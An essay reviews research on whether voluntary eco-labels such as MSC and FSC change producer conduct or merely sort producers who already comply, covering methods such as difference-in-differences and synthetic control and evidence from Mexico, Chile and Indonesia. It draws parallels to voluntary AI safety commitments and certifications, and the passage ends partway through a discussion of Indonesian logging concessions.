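# What eco-label impact studies predict about voluntary AI safety commitments and certifications

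## How voluntary labels work, in fisheries and forests and in AI

An eco-label is a mark that a producer may put on its goods once an outside firm has checked its conduct against published environmental rules. Most eco-labels are voluntary. The best-known ones cover wild fish, timber and farmed seafood, and economists and ecologists have studied their effects for about two decades. Similar measures have begun to appear in AI. Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have signed public safety promises, published rules for themselves and in some cases obtained certificates from outside auditors. There is still little evidence on these measures, whereas researchers have had time to assess eco-labels using satellite images of forests and estimates of fish stocks.

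The main question about any such label is whether some producers fish, log or farm differently to earn it, or whether it goes only to those who already met its rules and would have kept meeting them anyway. Shoppers cannot tell which has happened, because the labeled fish comes from a well-run fishery either way, but the label leaves more fish in the sea only if it changes how people fish.

Sorting is still useful to buyers. Deconinck and Hobeika (2023), in *Understanding the Impact of Consumer-Oriented Assurance Schemes*, an OECD review of labels on farm products, explain this using the term "credence attribute", which means a quality that customers cannot check before or after buying. Customers can see a lobster's colour in the shop and judge its taste at dinner, but they cannot tell whether it came from an overfished stock. If some customers will pay extra for lobster from a well-managed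 stock, any seller can claim to have it. Customers learn to distrust the claim, and even honest sellers lose the extra payment. A checked label solves this problem, but Deconinck and Hobeika warn that it may only "reshuffle" existing product flows. Suppose three fisheries in ten are well run and about a third of customers care. The label steers those customers to the three well-run fisheries, everyone else buys from the other seven, and all ten fisheries operate as before.

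A label may have an effect even when nothing visibly changes at a producer, because a well-run fishery might have let its standards slip without it. *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015) lists preventing such declines among the effects that advocates of certification expect. A producer's conduct should therefore be compared with what it would have done without the label (the counterfactual), rather than with what it did the year before.

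### The parts of a label, followed through one fishery

The spiny lobster fishery of the Bahamas is a convenient example. About 9,000 fishers work 45,000 square miles of sea there, according to the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), and the country exports more than four million pounds of tails a year, mainly to the United States and Europe. MSC is the standard owner, the non-profit organisation that writes the rules for the label and licenses its logo, but it does not inspect fisheries itself.

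MSC's rules are based on three principles: fishing must not deplete the stock, it must leave the surrounding ecosystem working, and an effective management system must govern it. Assessors score several performance indicators under each principle. According to the Bahamian improvement plan on FisheryProgress, a website that tracks such plans, a score below 60 on an indicator is a failure, and a score between 60 and 80 is a pass with conditions.

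A fishery can begin with a pre-assessment, a trial run against the rules. MRAG's *Bahamian lobster FIP*, a summary by a fisheries consultancy, reports that the conservation group WWF paid for one in the Bahamas in February 2009. Several indicators scored in the range for failure or a conditional pass. A workshop that May introduced a Fishery Improvement Project, a plan of repairs to get the fishery through the full assessment. According to Wendy Goyert of WWF, in MSC's *Bahamian spiny lobster fishery embarks on sustainability assessment*, by the time the fishery applied it had a harvest control rule (a rule fixed in advance for adjusting the catch to the state of the stock), a stock assessment, studies of what else the lobster traps were catching, and a system for collecting data. WWF is not a disinterested source, and the Bahamas might have done some of this anyway. But the exporters' association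 gave the economic benefits of certification and the prospect of new markets as its reasons, and all of these changes came before certification.

According to MSC's *Fishery certification guide*, pre-assessment is optional and confidential. A fishery that scores badly can therefore give up on certification without outsiders knowing, so the pass rate at full assessment is a poor measure of how strict the rules are.

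A certifier, an outside firm, carries out the full assessment. It audits the producer against the standard and issues or withholds the certificate. In the Bahamas, Control Union Pesca took 19 months and awarded the certificate on 7 August 2018, according to MSC's *Spiny Lobster Fishery Gains Sustainability Certification*. That was nine and a half years after WWF paid for the pre-assessment. *Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) Certification*, by another certifier, SCS Global Services, describes the usual steps. The certifier sends the fishery a priced proposal to sign. The audit team writes a draft report, the fishery and two independent peer reviewers read it, and the certifier posts it for public comment. If nobody objects to the final report, the fishery receives a certificate valid for five years, with an audit every year.

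The producer chooses and pays its own certifier. The main safeguard is accreditation, in which another body checks the certifiers and can suspend them. Assurance Services International does this for MSC and for the leading forest and fish-farm labels.

Fisheries often pass certification with conditions, which are improvements they must make by a deadline. *Wild-caught fish populations targeted by MSC-certified fisheries have higher relative abundance*, a study by researchers at MSC and the University of Washington, explains that a fishery receives a condition when it meets the minimum on an indicator but falls short of best practice. The certifier checks progress at yearly audits. If the fishery misses the deadline or otherwise stops complying, the certifier suspends its certificate, and it cannot use the logo until it fixes the problem. Suspensions are fairly rare. Conditions are relevant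 to whether labels change producers' practices or just identify producers that already meet the standard, because they require further improvements from producers that are already certified.

Suspensions have at times covered a lot of fish. In March 2021, fisheries with suspended certificates landed 3% of the world's wild marine catch, and those with active certificates landed 14%. Five years later the suspended share was 0.1%, according to MSC's 2025-26 annual report, *Progress and Partnership in Sustainable Seafood*.

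A fishery's certificate can be suspended for reasons other than the fishers' own actions. The Gulf of Maine lobster fishery, certified in 2016, temporarily lost its certificate in 2020 after a federal judge ruled that the US government had broken the Endangered Species Act in authorising the fishery. The certificate was restored in 2021 with new management measures, according to *Recertification of Lobster Fishery Would Harm Right Whales, Mislead Consumers* by the campaign group NRDC. In July 2022 a court again found that the fishery did not comply with the law, because it overlaps with the habitat of the North Atlantic right whale, which can become entangled in fishing gear. The certifier, MRAG Americas, did an extra audit, and MSC (2022) announced a suspension from 15 December. The audit had found no evidence that the fishery was entangling whales, according to SeafoodSource's *Maine lobster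 fishery MSC certification to be suspended for a second time*. The fishery failed because MSC's rules require compliance with all relevant laws. NRDC thought the certifier was too lenient and had formally objected to its recommendation to renew the certificate.

The industry group behind the certificate then dropped its bid for renewal, at least for the time being, according to SeafoodSource's *Maine lobster fishery drops Marine Stewardship Council recertification bid*. Nobody could make the group stay, because the label is voluntary and a producer without it loses only the benefits it was bringing in.

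### FSC, MSC and ASC

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) is the oldest of the three big labels. The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio produced no agreement to stop deforestation, so in 1993 a group of businesses, environmentalists and community leaders met in Toronto to try a market-based approach instead. They offered it as an alternative to boycotts of forest products, which, according to FSC's *Our History*, had backfired by making forest land less valuable. FSC's members sit in environmental, social and economic chambers, and decisions need the agreement of all three. Certifiers audit forests against ten principles. They also issue chain-of-custody certificates to the companies that process and trade the wood, so that the final products can carry the logo. FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives a certified area of 171.4 million hectares, with 1,678 forest certificates and 68,037 chain-of-custody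 certificates. That area is about 4% of the world's 4.06 billion hectares of forest, a total from Wood Central's *More Than 7 Per Cent of the World's Forests Are Now PEFC-Certified*. PEFC is a rival label with a larger area. Tropical deforestation was an important reason for founding FSC, as Blackman and colleagues note, but only 13.5 million hectares of its certified area, roughly 8%, are tropical.

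MSC followed in 1997. The Grand Banks cod fishery off Canada had collapsed in 1992, and 35,000 fishers and plant workers lost their jobs. WWF and the consumer-goods company Unilever began talks in 1995 and signed a statement of intent the next year, according to MSC's *Our History*. In March 2026, MSC had 624 certified wild-catch fisheries and 39 suspended ones, with 86 more in assessment and 40 in a programme for fisheries that hope to enter assessment within five years. Certified fisheries land 18.4% of the world's wild marine catch, or between 14 and 15 million tonnes by MSC's figures. Sales of fish with the logo came to 1.5 million tonnes. Processing removes much of a fish's weight, but even so, most certified fish seems to reach its final buyer without the logo.

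The Aquaculture Stewardship Council (ASC) certifies fish farms, as MSC certifies wild fisheries. It launched in 2010 with the Dutch Sustainable Trade Initiative (IDH) and WWF Netherlands as partners, according to ASC. It now has 2,543 certified farms in 51 countries, which produced more than 2.9 million tonnes of seafood in 2025. Certifiers completed 1,454 farm audits that year, and 28 certificates were under suspension at some point because farms had not corrected faults. These numbers come from ASC's own press release, *ASC 2025 Impact Report Reveals Nearly 7,000 Verified Farm Improvements*, carried by Ohlemeier (2026). The nearly 7,000 improvements were made at certified farms, and without a similar count for uncertified farms, it is hard to know how many the label caused.

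### The intended chain of causes

All three labels rest on the same theory. Some buyers prefer goods from well-run producers. The label lets them find those goods, so certified producers get a higher price or get into shops that would otherwise reject them. Other producers see this and change their practices to qualify, which benefits the forest or the fish stock. Blackman and colleagues add that lenders can also favour certified producers, and that certification can have effects outside the market, such as spreading technical knowledge. Fishing fleets often cannot set their own catch limits, so fishers who want a certificate may also lobby the government for better management.

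The chain can break at the start if shoppers don't act on the label. MSC's consumer survey, which covers 23 countries and regions, found that awareness of its label rose from 37% in 2016 to 53% in 2026. But Deconinck and Hobeika found a wide gap between what shoppers say and what they buy. Taste, health and price usually matter more to them, and even well-established food labels have small market shares. Retailers supply some of the missing demand. All of the own-brand tuna at Tesco, the largest British supermarket chain, carried the MSC label by the end of 2025, so customers who buy it get certified tuna whether or not they care about the label. Much of the demand for certified fish may depend on a fairly small number of corporate buyers.

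The incentive can also fail to pass from the buyer to the producer. *The promise and pitfalls of Marine Stewardship Council certification*, a case study of Maine lobster, concluded that certification was unlikely to bring fishermen a higher price, though it could preserve their access to buyers who want only certified fish. That access is a strong incentive only where most large buyers insist on the label.

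For a label to work, the reward must also change how producers behave. A producer who already meets the rules need only pay for an audit to collect the reward, while one who is far from meeting them faces years of work, as the Bahamas did. Joining is therefore easiest for producers with the least to change, which is why researchers worry so much about selection effects. Lax rules or a lenient certifier would also let other producers in without much change. Even real changes by certified producers may do little for nature if the harm moves to uncertified ones, a problem known as leakage.

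### The AI counterparts

In early 2023, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a British government body, interviewed experts from sectors including aerospace, nuclear safety, medical devices and sustainability. Its report, *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), concluded that certification was consistently among the last parts of governance to mature, after principles, standards and assessment methods. Many AI standards were still drafts at that point, and CDEI doubted that voluntary schemes were ready to establish trust.

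AI companies started with voluntary commitments, which here means public promises about safety that no law compels. In July 2023 seven companies agreed to a list of commitments with the White House, and eight more joined that September. They promised, among other things, to have their models tested internally and externally before release and to share information about risks. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more specific promise to the British and South Korean governments that each would publish a safety framework. This is a developer's own set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs in 2023.

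Certificates came next, after the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard covers how an organisation manages its AI work. Accredited certifiers audit companies against it much as they audit fisheries, but they examine the company's procedures, not the safety of a particular model. Separately, outside testers such as the non-profit METR and the UK AI Security Institute examine some models, often before release, with whatever access the developer agrees to give.

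| Instrument | Standard owner | Outside certifier | Accreditation | Regular audits | Conditions and suspension | Logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSC label, for comparison | MSC | Yes | Yes | Yearly | Yes | On the product |
| White House commitments | None; government and companies agreed the text | No | No | No | No | No |
| Seoul commitments | None; governments and companies agreed the text | No | No | No | No | No |
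| Company safety framework | The developer itself | No | No | Only if the developer arranges them | Only those it sets itself | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | ISO and IEC | Yes | Available | Yearly | Yes | Certifier's mark, for the company and not its models |
| Outside audit of a model | Usually none | A tester, but no certificate | No | Varies by developer and model | No | No |

The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is the only AI instrument here with nearly all the parts of a label, but it is only loosely related to what most people worry about in a frontier model. Safety frameworks deal with dangerous capabilities directly, but the developer writes the rules, judges its own compliance and can revise the text. The equivalent in fishing would be the Bahamian exporters drafting the standard and scoring themselves against it. Published rules still give outsiders something to hold the company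 to, although the company has no certificate to lose if it breaks them.

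## How to separate a label's effect from the choice of who joins

Comparing producers that have a label with producers that do not can be a badly misleading way to judge the label's effect. *The Experimental Ideal*, a chapter of an econometrics textbook by Angrist and Pischke, illustrates the problem with hospitals. In a 2005 American survey that scored health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), people who had spent a night in hospital in the past year averaged 2.79, and everyone else averaged 2.07. This gap does not show that hospitals make people ill, because people who go to hospital are less healthy to begin with. They may still be better off than if they had stayed at home.

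With eco-labels the error usually runs in the other direction, because well-run producers find it easier to join.

### The gap has two parts

Take some measure of conduct, such as the share of a label's rules that a producer follows. Let Y₁ be a group's average conduct with the label and Y₀ its average conduct without it. C stands for the certified producers and U for the uncertified ones. Then:

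```
Y₁(C) − Y₀(U)  =  (Y₁(C) − Y₀(C))  +  (Y₀(C) − Y₀(U))
observed gap   =  effect on the certified  +  selection bias
```

Y₀(C) is the counterfactual, meaning how the certified producers would have behaved if the label had never existed. The effect on the certified is the difference between their actual conduct and Y₀(C). Selection bias is how far apart the certified and uncertified producers would have been without the label. The equation is always true because it only subtracts Y₀(C) and adds it back. But nobody can observe Y₀(C), so nobody can tell from data on the gap alone how much of it is the label's effect and how much is selection bias.

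In an invented example, producers that join a label follow 80% of its rules beforehand and 85% afterwards, while the others go from 30% to 35% over the same years. The gap between the two groups is 50 points both before and after. If the joiners would have gained the same 5 points without the label, perhaps because a new law raised everyone's compliance, then Y₀(C) is 85%, the label's effect is zero, and selection bias accounts for the entire final gap.

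If the joiners instead reach 92%, with everything else the same, the final gap between joiners and non-joiners is 57 points, of which 7 are the label's effect. Comparing the joiners before and after joining gives 12 points, which also overstates the effect because 5 of those points would have come without the label.

### Who joins

A simple model shows where selection bias comes from. Suppose the label brings each certified producer a benefit b and costs it an audit fee f. Each producer also has its own compliance cost c, which covers whatever it must change to meet the rules. It joins if b is at least f + c.

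Let b = 10 and f = 2, so that a producer joins if its c is no more than 8. Out of 100 producers, 40 already meet the rules (c = 0), 10 need modest changes (c = 5) and 50 need expensive ones (c = 30). The first two groups join, so the label has 50 producers, 10 of which have changed something.

All the certified producers comply and none of the others do, a gap of 100 points. Without the label, 40 of the 50 joiners would still have complied, so the identity splits the gap into 80 points of selection bias and a 20-point effect on the certified. The joiners collect 500 in total benefits, of which 400 goes to producers that changed nothing.

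| Benefit b | Producers that join | Producers that change |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 0 | 0 |
| From 2 to just under 7 | 40 | 0 |
| From 7 to just under 32 | 50 | 10 |
| 32 or more | 100 | 60 |

The worst producers join only when b reaches 32, more than three times its starting level. Raising b from 10 to 31 pays the same 50 producers more without changing anyone's conduct. Real producers' costs are spread more evenly, so participation would rise more gradually, but the producers with the most to change would still join last.

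The standard owner could tighten the rules instead. Suppose a new rule costs every producer 4. The 40 good producers still join, since 2 + 4 is less than 10, but they now have to change something to qualify. The middle group's compliance cost rises to 9, so it drops out, since 9 + 2 is more than 10. The label gains 40 small improvements but loses 10 larger ones, so the net effect could be better or worse.

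If producers can get the label without meeting the rules, the cost of compliance is effectively zero for everyone. All 100 join and none of them changes. Something close to this may have happened with the Sustainable Slopes Program, a voluntary scheme set up by the American ski industry's own association. Blackman and Rivera (2010), in *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification*, describe two studies that compared outside ratings of member and non-member ski areas, with a statistical correction for self-selection. In the scheme's first years the non-members did better. Later the two groups were about level on most measures. The scheme had no specific standards, no outside oversight and no penalties. (Rivera co-wrote both of the ski studies as well as the review.)

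A label can have a real effect even when selection is heavy. In Cauca, Colombia, well over half of coffee growers met most organic standards before organic certification arrived, often because they were too poor to buy chemicals. Blackman reports in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, that certification still reduced the use of chemical fertilisers and pesticides and increased the use of organic fertiliser. In the model's terms, Cauca had a large group with c near zero and a middle group that changed its practices because of the label.

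### How researchers estimate the counterfactual

The cleanest method would be to assign certification at random. Blackman and Rivera (2011), in *Producer-Level Benefits of Sustainability Certification*, suggest randomly choosing which towns a label's promoters approach, or making a random sample of successful applicants wait a year or two for the certificate. They do not discuss a drawback of the second design, which is that successful applicants have already made the changes needed to qualify, so the comparison would miss most of the label's effect on them. Randomising the promotion avoids this problem. None of the studies they reviewed used either method.

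Romero, Sills and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of the impacts of Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certification*, point out that FSC's founders did not plan for a rigorous evaluation, so nobody collected baseline data. Researchers have since had to use producers that did not join to estimate what would have happened without certification.

**Matching** pairs each certified producer with an uncertified one that is similar in traits such as size, location and education, and uses the partner's conduct as the estimate of Y₀(C). Researchers can match only on traits they have measured. Blackman and Rivera give management skill as an example of a trait that usually goes unmeasured. A skilled manager may both seek certification and run a cleaner farm. In one study of Fair Trade coffee in Costa Rica, all the certified farmers belonged to one cooperative and all the comparison farmers to another,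 so even well-matched households could not show whether a difference came from Fair Trade or from belonging to a better or worse cooperative.

In the joining model, every producer that already met the rules stood to gain 8 by joining. One that stayed out had some reason to turn that down, perhaps a disorganised manager or buyers who do not care about labels, and the same reason may affect its conduct. The producers that look like the best matches for those that joined can therefore be unusual.

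**Difference-in-differences** compares changes instead of levels, subtracting the change among uncertified producers from the change among certified ones. In the second version of the invented example this gives (92 − 80) − (35 − 30) = 7, the right answer, and in the first version it gives zero, because the 50-point head start cancels out. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it arguably the most popular research design of its type. Matched difference-in-differences adds matching, so that each certified producer's change is compared with that of a similar uncertified one.

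The method assumes what economists call parallel trends. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023) explains that this allows the two groups to start at different levels but requires that, without the label, they would have changed by the same amount on average. Suppose the joiners were already improving quickly and would have reached 90% without the label. The label's effect is then 2 points, but the method still gives an estimate of 7.

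Whether parallel trends is plausible depends on why producers join. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) derives the condition for several kinds of choice, including the one in the joining model, where producers know their gains and costs and join if the gain is larger. In that case, the change a producer would have made without joining must be unrelated, on average, to whatever determined those gains and costs. The condition fails if, for example, fisheries join because new managers are making compliance cheaper every year.

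Estimates of a label's effect can also be biased when participants join after a bad spell. Marx, Tamer and Tang (2022) conclude in *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices* that parallel trends are likely to fail when decisions depend on past outcomes. In the classic example, people's earnings tended to fall just before they enrolled in job training. If a logging company seeks a certificate after an unusually bad year, some of its later improvement may be a return to normal.

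### Improvement before entry, and leakage

Difference-in-differences also assumes that the label has no effect before certification, an assumption that fits eco-labels poorly. The Bahamian lobster fishery, for example, made its known changes before it was certified, so a study that used the year before certification as its baseline would have missed nearly all of them.

Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, gives a formula for the size of the error:

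```
effect on the certified  =  difference-in-differences estimate
                            +  effect already present at the baseline
                            −  difference in underlying trends
```

In the earlier example where joiners end at 92%, if preparing for the audit had already raised them from 80% to 86% when researchers took the baseline, the estimate would be (92 − 86) − 5 = 1 point. The true effect would be 7 points, because it includes the 6 points gained during preparation.

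The correction is easy here only because the example gives the 6. In real data, researchers may see future joiners improving faster than other producers before they join. The usual estimate is too low if the joiners were preparing for the label, but they could just as well have been improving for their own reasons, which would probably make it too high. Fenaroli shows that researchers cannot distinguish these explanations using the data from before entry. They can move the baseline back to before preparation began, but then they need to know when that was, and the two groups' underlying trends must stay parallel for longer. It helps to know more about the particular producers. For example, a dated improvement plan that names a label requirement the producer does not yet meet is decent evidence of preparation.

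A study that sorts forests only into "certified" and "uncertified" may be comparing certified forests with forests that are halfway through the same changes as they prepare for certification. Romero and colleagues instead describe forests as lying along a continuum, from those that have never considered certification to those that have held it for years or lost it.

Leakage causes a different error, because the comparison only works if the label doesn't affect uncertified producers. Suppose certified fleets leave a sensitive area, uncertified boats move in, and the uncertified group ends at 33% instead of 35%. The difference-in-differences estimate rises to 12 − 3 = 9 points because the label made the other producers worse. If the groups are equal in size, the label's average effect across all producers is only 2.5 points. If uncertified producers instead copy their certified neighbours and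 reach 38%, the estimate falls to 4 points, even though the label did more good than it would have without the copying.

### When there are only a few certified producers

All of these methods work best with many certified and uncertified producers, but a country may have only a handful of certified forests. **Synthetic control** can be used to study a single certified producer. It compares that producer with a weighted mix of uncertified ones, with the weights chosen so that the mix closely matches the certified producer's record before certification. Any later difference between the two is the estimated effect.

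*Does Certification Change the Trajectory of Tree Cover in Working Forests* (Rana and Sills, 2018) compares three FSC-certified forests, one each in Brazil, Gabon and Indonesia, with synthetic controls, using satellite data on tree cover up to 2012. The Brazilian forest was certified in December 2004. It lost less tree cover than its synthetic control in the first year, more in each of the next four, and less again in 2010 and 2012. Rana and Sills suggest that logging in response to market demand may explain the swings, since satellites record both felled trees and cleared land as lost cover. Comparing the forest with the average uncertified forest in its region makes certification look ineffective, because the certified forest lost more cover in every year except 2007, but this includes the years before it was certified.

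Placebo tests check whether such differences could be due to chance by looking for equally large "effects" in forests that never had the certificate. In these tests, the Indonesian forest had significantly less loss in both observable years, while the one in Gabon showed no significant difference in any year.

These estimates rest on short pre-certification records, about four years in the Brazilian case, and Rana and Sills could not build a plausible comparison for every certified forest. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026) used simulations to test whether a closer fit before treatment goes with a more accurate estimate, and concluded that treating fit as a measure of accuracy is "overly optimistic at best". *Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Pre-Treatment Fit* (Ferman and Pinto, 2019) shows that when the fit is imperfect, the estimate is generally biased if unobserved factors affect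 who joins, however long the record. Synthetic control can therefore be used when few participants have joined, but it does not remove the selection problem.

### "No effect found" and "no effect"

A study may find no significant effect because the label does nothing or because the sample was too small to detect what it did. One of the coffee studies that Blackman and Rivera reviewed compared 10 organic farms with 10 conventional ones. Suppose a study with 10 matched pairs measures compliance, and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 20 points. The 95% confidence interval would extend about 14 points on either side of the estimate, and a true effect of 7 points would usually go undetected. An 80% chance of detecting that effect would require roughly 65 pairs.

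It therefore helps to check a study's confidence interval before its conclusion. An estimate of zero, give or take 1 point, is good evidence that a label changed little, but if the margin is 14 points, the label could still work quite well. Imprecision also affects the usual check on parallel trends, which tests whether the groups were already diverging before certification. Roth and colleagues warn that these tests often have low power, so a pass may mean little. Studies may also end too soon to detect an effect. Blackman and Rivera note that some logging practices affect regrowth only after many years, while most studies look at the first few.

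### Blackman and Rivera's two counts

Blackman and Rivera searched for studies of certification's effects on producers and sorted them by whether they had a credible counterfactual. They published the results twice, with different totals.

| | 2010 version | 2011 version |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that met the criteria | 37 | 46 |
| Studies with a credible counterfactual | 14 | 11 |
| Of these, studies that found a benefit | 6 | 4 |
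| Credible studies of environmental effects | 4 | 2 |
| Of these, studies that found a benefit | 1 | 0 |

The 2010 version accepted unpublished work and any farm product. The 2011 version required peer review or an outside publisher, and covered only bananas, coffee, fish, forest products and tourism. Three credible studies were therefore dropped, and no new ones were added. The first, *Does eco-certification have environmental benefits?* by Blackman and Naranjo, was still a working paper. It matched organic coffee farms in Costa Rica, using data on more than 6,000 farms, and was the only one of the 14 studies to find an environmental benefit. The second, a Kenyan study that found social benefits from Fair Trade, covered crops outside the five sectors, such as mangoes and okra. The third was an institute's report on FSC in the Brazilian Amazon, which compared four certified forest associations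 with two uncertified ones and found small effects. The first two had counted as positive results, so the total fell from 6 out of 14 to 4 out of 11.

The total still rose because the later version counted 35 weak studies instead of 23. The 2010 version had set aside one of them, a case study of a single hotel chain, as relevant but not really about impact.

All four benefits in the 2011 count were economic, and two had caveats. Organic certification in Uganda, for instance, was associated with 75% higher net coffee revenue, but mainly because the scheme made farmers process their coffee before selling it. A producer's extra income is part of b in the joining model, so these studies are evidence that a label can reward the producers that join, but not that those producers changed their conduct.

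The studies behind the "4 out of 11" count covered different schemes and outcomes, some had tiny samples, and a count of significant results ignores the size of the effects, so the figure should not be read as a 36% success rate for certification. In *Environmental Certification and the Global Environment Facility*, a version written for the Facility, which is a large funder of such schemes, Blackman and Rivera (2010) say that the thin evidence does not mean past spending on certification failed. They advise funding only projects designed to measure their own effects. They also complain that project designs typically plan for weak standards, cheating and low participation but ignore self-selection.

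By the time Blackman wrote in Resources, the two organic coffee studies had brought his count of rigorous environmental evaluations from two to four. Both coffee studies found a benefit, while the two ski studies found none. Blackman hypothesizes that the results differ because organic certification has strict, well-defined rules and outside inspectors. The ski scheme had neither, and in that respect it is more like the White House commitments on AI than like MSC. Four studies in two industries are limited evidence for this explanation.

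Neither count included a credible study of fish, and the only one on timber was the small Brazilian report. No study in either version compared certified and uncertified producers both before and after certification. Researchers have since made that comparison for forests in Mexico and Chile, and others have compared certified fish stocks with uncertified ones.

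## What certification has changed in forests

In Mexico, Blackman and colleagues found no sign that FSC certification slowed deforestation. They used satellite images to track annual tree cover from 2001 to 2012 in 3,010 forests with logging permits, 64 of which were certified at some point. The certified forests were unusual in that they averaged about 19,000 hectares, compared with 3,200 for the others, and nearly all belonged to communities. FSC's early promoters in Mexico had also focused on forests that were already well managed rather than those with serious deforestation or illegal logging.

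To deal with this selection effect, Blackman and colleagues followed each forest over time. They compared the certified forests with all the uncertified ones, then with a matched group, and finally compared the certified forests' years with a certificate to their years without one.

The forests lost on average 0.11% of their area a year, or about 4 hectares in a forest of average size. The estimated effect of certification was 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points more clearing a year, but no estimate was statistically significant. For the matched sample, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.03 points less clearing to 0.09 points more. So certification could have cut clearing by about a quarter without the study detecting it, but a cut of half or more is unlikely.

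Blackman and colleagues looked separately at the two years before certification to catch changes made in preparation for the audit. They found no effect there either, though they would have missed any earlier changes. The estimated effect was close to zero in most years, but clearing rose in the fourth year of a certificate and dropped in the fifth, the year before recertification. Managers may have been clearing ahead of the auditors' return, although the rise was not statistically significant and could easily be chance.

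Blackman and colleagues' 2018 version of the study used matched difference-in-differences and again found no detectable effect. The satellite data show whether tree cover disappeared but not whether a standing forest was in worse condition. This gap matters because FSC allows logging, so its main benefit could be less degradation (damage that leaves a forest standing but poorer).

### What auditors ask certified forests to fix

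Correction requests also provide evidence on how certification affects management. In a correction request, FSC's counterpart to an MSC condition, an auditor lists the changes a forest must make to get or keep its certificate. Blackman and colleagues summarise several studies of these requests, whose findings conflict.

Blackman, Raimondi and Cubbage (2014) read more than 1,000 corrective action requests issued to 35 Mexican forests. Most dealt with minor procedural issues, and they focused more on social, economic and legal matters than on environmental changes on the ground. In Bolivia, Nebel and colleagues (2005) also found that most requests concerned minor, easily corrected faults, probably because the certified forests were already among the best managed.

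Newsom and Hewitt (2005) found the opposite in 129 randomly selected forests in 21 countries, where most requests called for substantive changes on the ground. The Rainforest Alliance published the study, and its own SmartWood programme had certified the forests. Peña-Claros and colleagues (2009) studied 123 forests in tropical Latin America and the Caribbean and found that auditors raised a given issue less often at recertification than at the first certification, which suggests improvement.

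I would not put much weight on either side.

Correction requests show what an auditor asked for, but there are no uncertified forests to compare them with. A short list can mean that the forest was well managed, that the auditor was lenient, or that managers fixed the larger problems before the audit, as the Bahamian lobster fishery did. The improvement at recertification may also have occurred because the forests with the most problems did not apply again. At least 100 Mexican forests have obtained FSC certificates since 1996, but only 48 still held one in 2015.

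### Chile: two labels and a moratorium

The best evidence that certification can protect forests comes from Chile. By the end of the twentieth century, the main cause of deforestation there was replacing natural forest with pine and eucalyptus plantations. A law to protect native forest spent 15 years in parliament before it passed in 2007. In the meantime, American retailers began asking for more sustainable wood.

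*Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests* (Heilmayr and Lambin, 2016) describes three schemes that grew out of this pressure. The forestry trade association and several quasi-governmental agencies created a national label, CERTFOR, and the two largest timber companies, Arauco and CMPC, sought it for most of their subsidiaries. Other companies chose FSC. In September 2002 the campaign group ForestEthics advertised in the New York Times as part of a campaign urging Americans to buy Chilean wood only if it was FSC-certified. Home Depot, a large American home-improvement chain, then helped bring the companies and their critics together. In 2003 Arauco and CMPC signed an agreement with Home Depot and ten environmental groups not to clear natural forest on their properties. A third company joined in 2007, and the moratorium's members then owned 64% of the country's plantations.

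All three schemes prohibited converting natural forest to plantations and called for outside monitoring. Because they had much the same rule and operated in Chile at about the same time, there is a rare chance to compare them.

Heilmayr and Lambin calculated how fast timber companies converted natural forest on each of their properties in 1986–2001 and 2001–2011, and compared the changes using matched difference-in-differences. FSC alone lowered the annual conversion rate by 0.870 ± 0.373 percentage points, and the moratorium alone lowered it by 0.508 ± 0.304 points. Both effects are large relative to the average rate across all the properties, which was 2.35% a year in the first period. CERTFOR alone had no significant effect, and it did worse than either of the others in direct comparisons.

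When Heilmayr and Lambin pooled all the schemes, the reduction was 0.338 points, or between 2% and 23% of the conversion rate. This pooled result is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for similarities between properties owned by the same company, but the separate results for FSC and the moratorium still are.

Properties with FSC had been converting forest more slowly than other plantation properties before they joined, which is the usual selection effect. The moratorium covered properties that had been converting forest quickly, because campaigners chose its members as targets. The method allows for these different starting levels, but with only one period before the schemes and one after, it can't test for parallel trends. The FSC companies may already have been slowing their forest conversion before they joined.

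The label's effect is also hard to separate from the campaign's. Arauco and CMPC first backed CERTFOR as an alternative to FSC, and pursued FSC only after environmental groups kept criticising CERTFOR. In the joining model from the previous section, a threat to their American sales makes the benefit b very large, so even companies with a lot to change have a reason to join. The Chilean result is therefore evidence about FSC backed by a major buyer and a hostile advertising campaign, and a label without that support might do much less.

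Heilmayr and Lambin suggest another explanation for the ranking, which is that schemes work better when companies and environmental groups write the rules together. FSC's Chilean standard was written this way, while industry wrote CERTFOR largely without environmental groups. But they acknowledge that three schemes are too few to show that collaboration was the cause. Combining schemes on one property did not seem to help, and in some comparisons properties with two schemes did worse than those with one.

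Together, the schemes saved an estimated 3,820 hectares of natural forest, while owners of the properties in the study converted 124,000 hectares. The larger figure starts in 1986, long before any of the schemes existed, so the comparison slightly understates their effect. All three schemes were supposed to stop conversion completely, but they only slowed it. Heilmayr and Lambin found no sign that clearing had moved to neighbouring properties, although their test would not have detected leakage through the timber market to more distant land.

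### Logging concessions in Borneo and the Congo Basin

The tropical evidence is weaker, partly because few tropical forests are certified. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, studied four certified logging concessions in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. They matched 67 villages in or overlapping these concessions with 33 similar villages in uncertified concessions. They report that FSC certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008. The estimate is 4.97 points with a standard error of 2.90, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 10.7 and includes zero.

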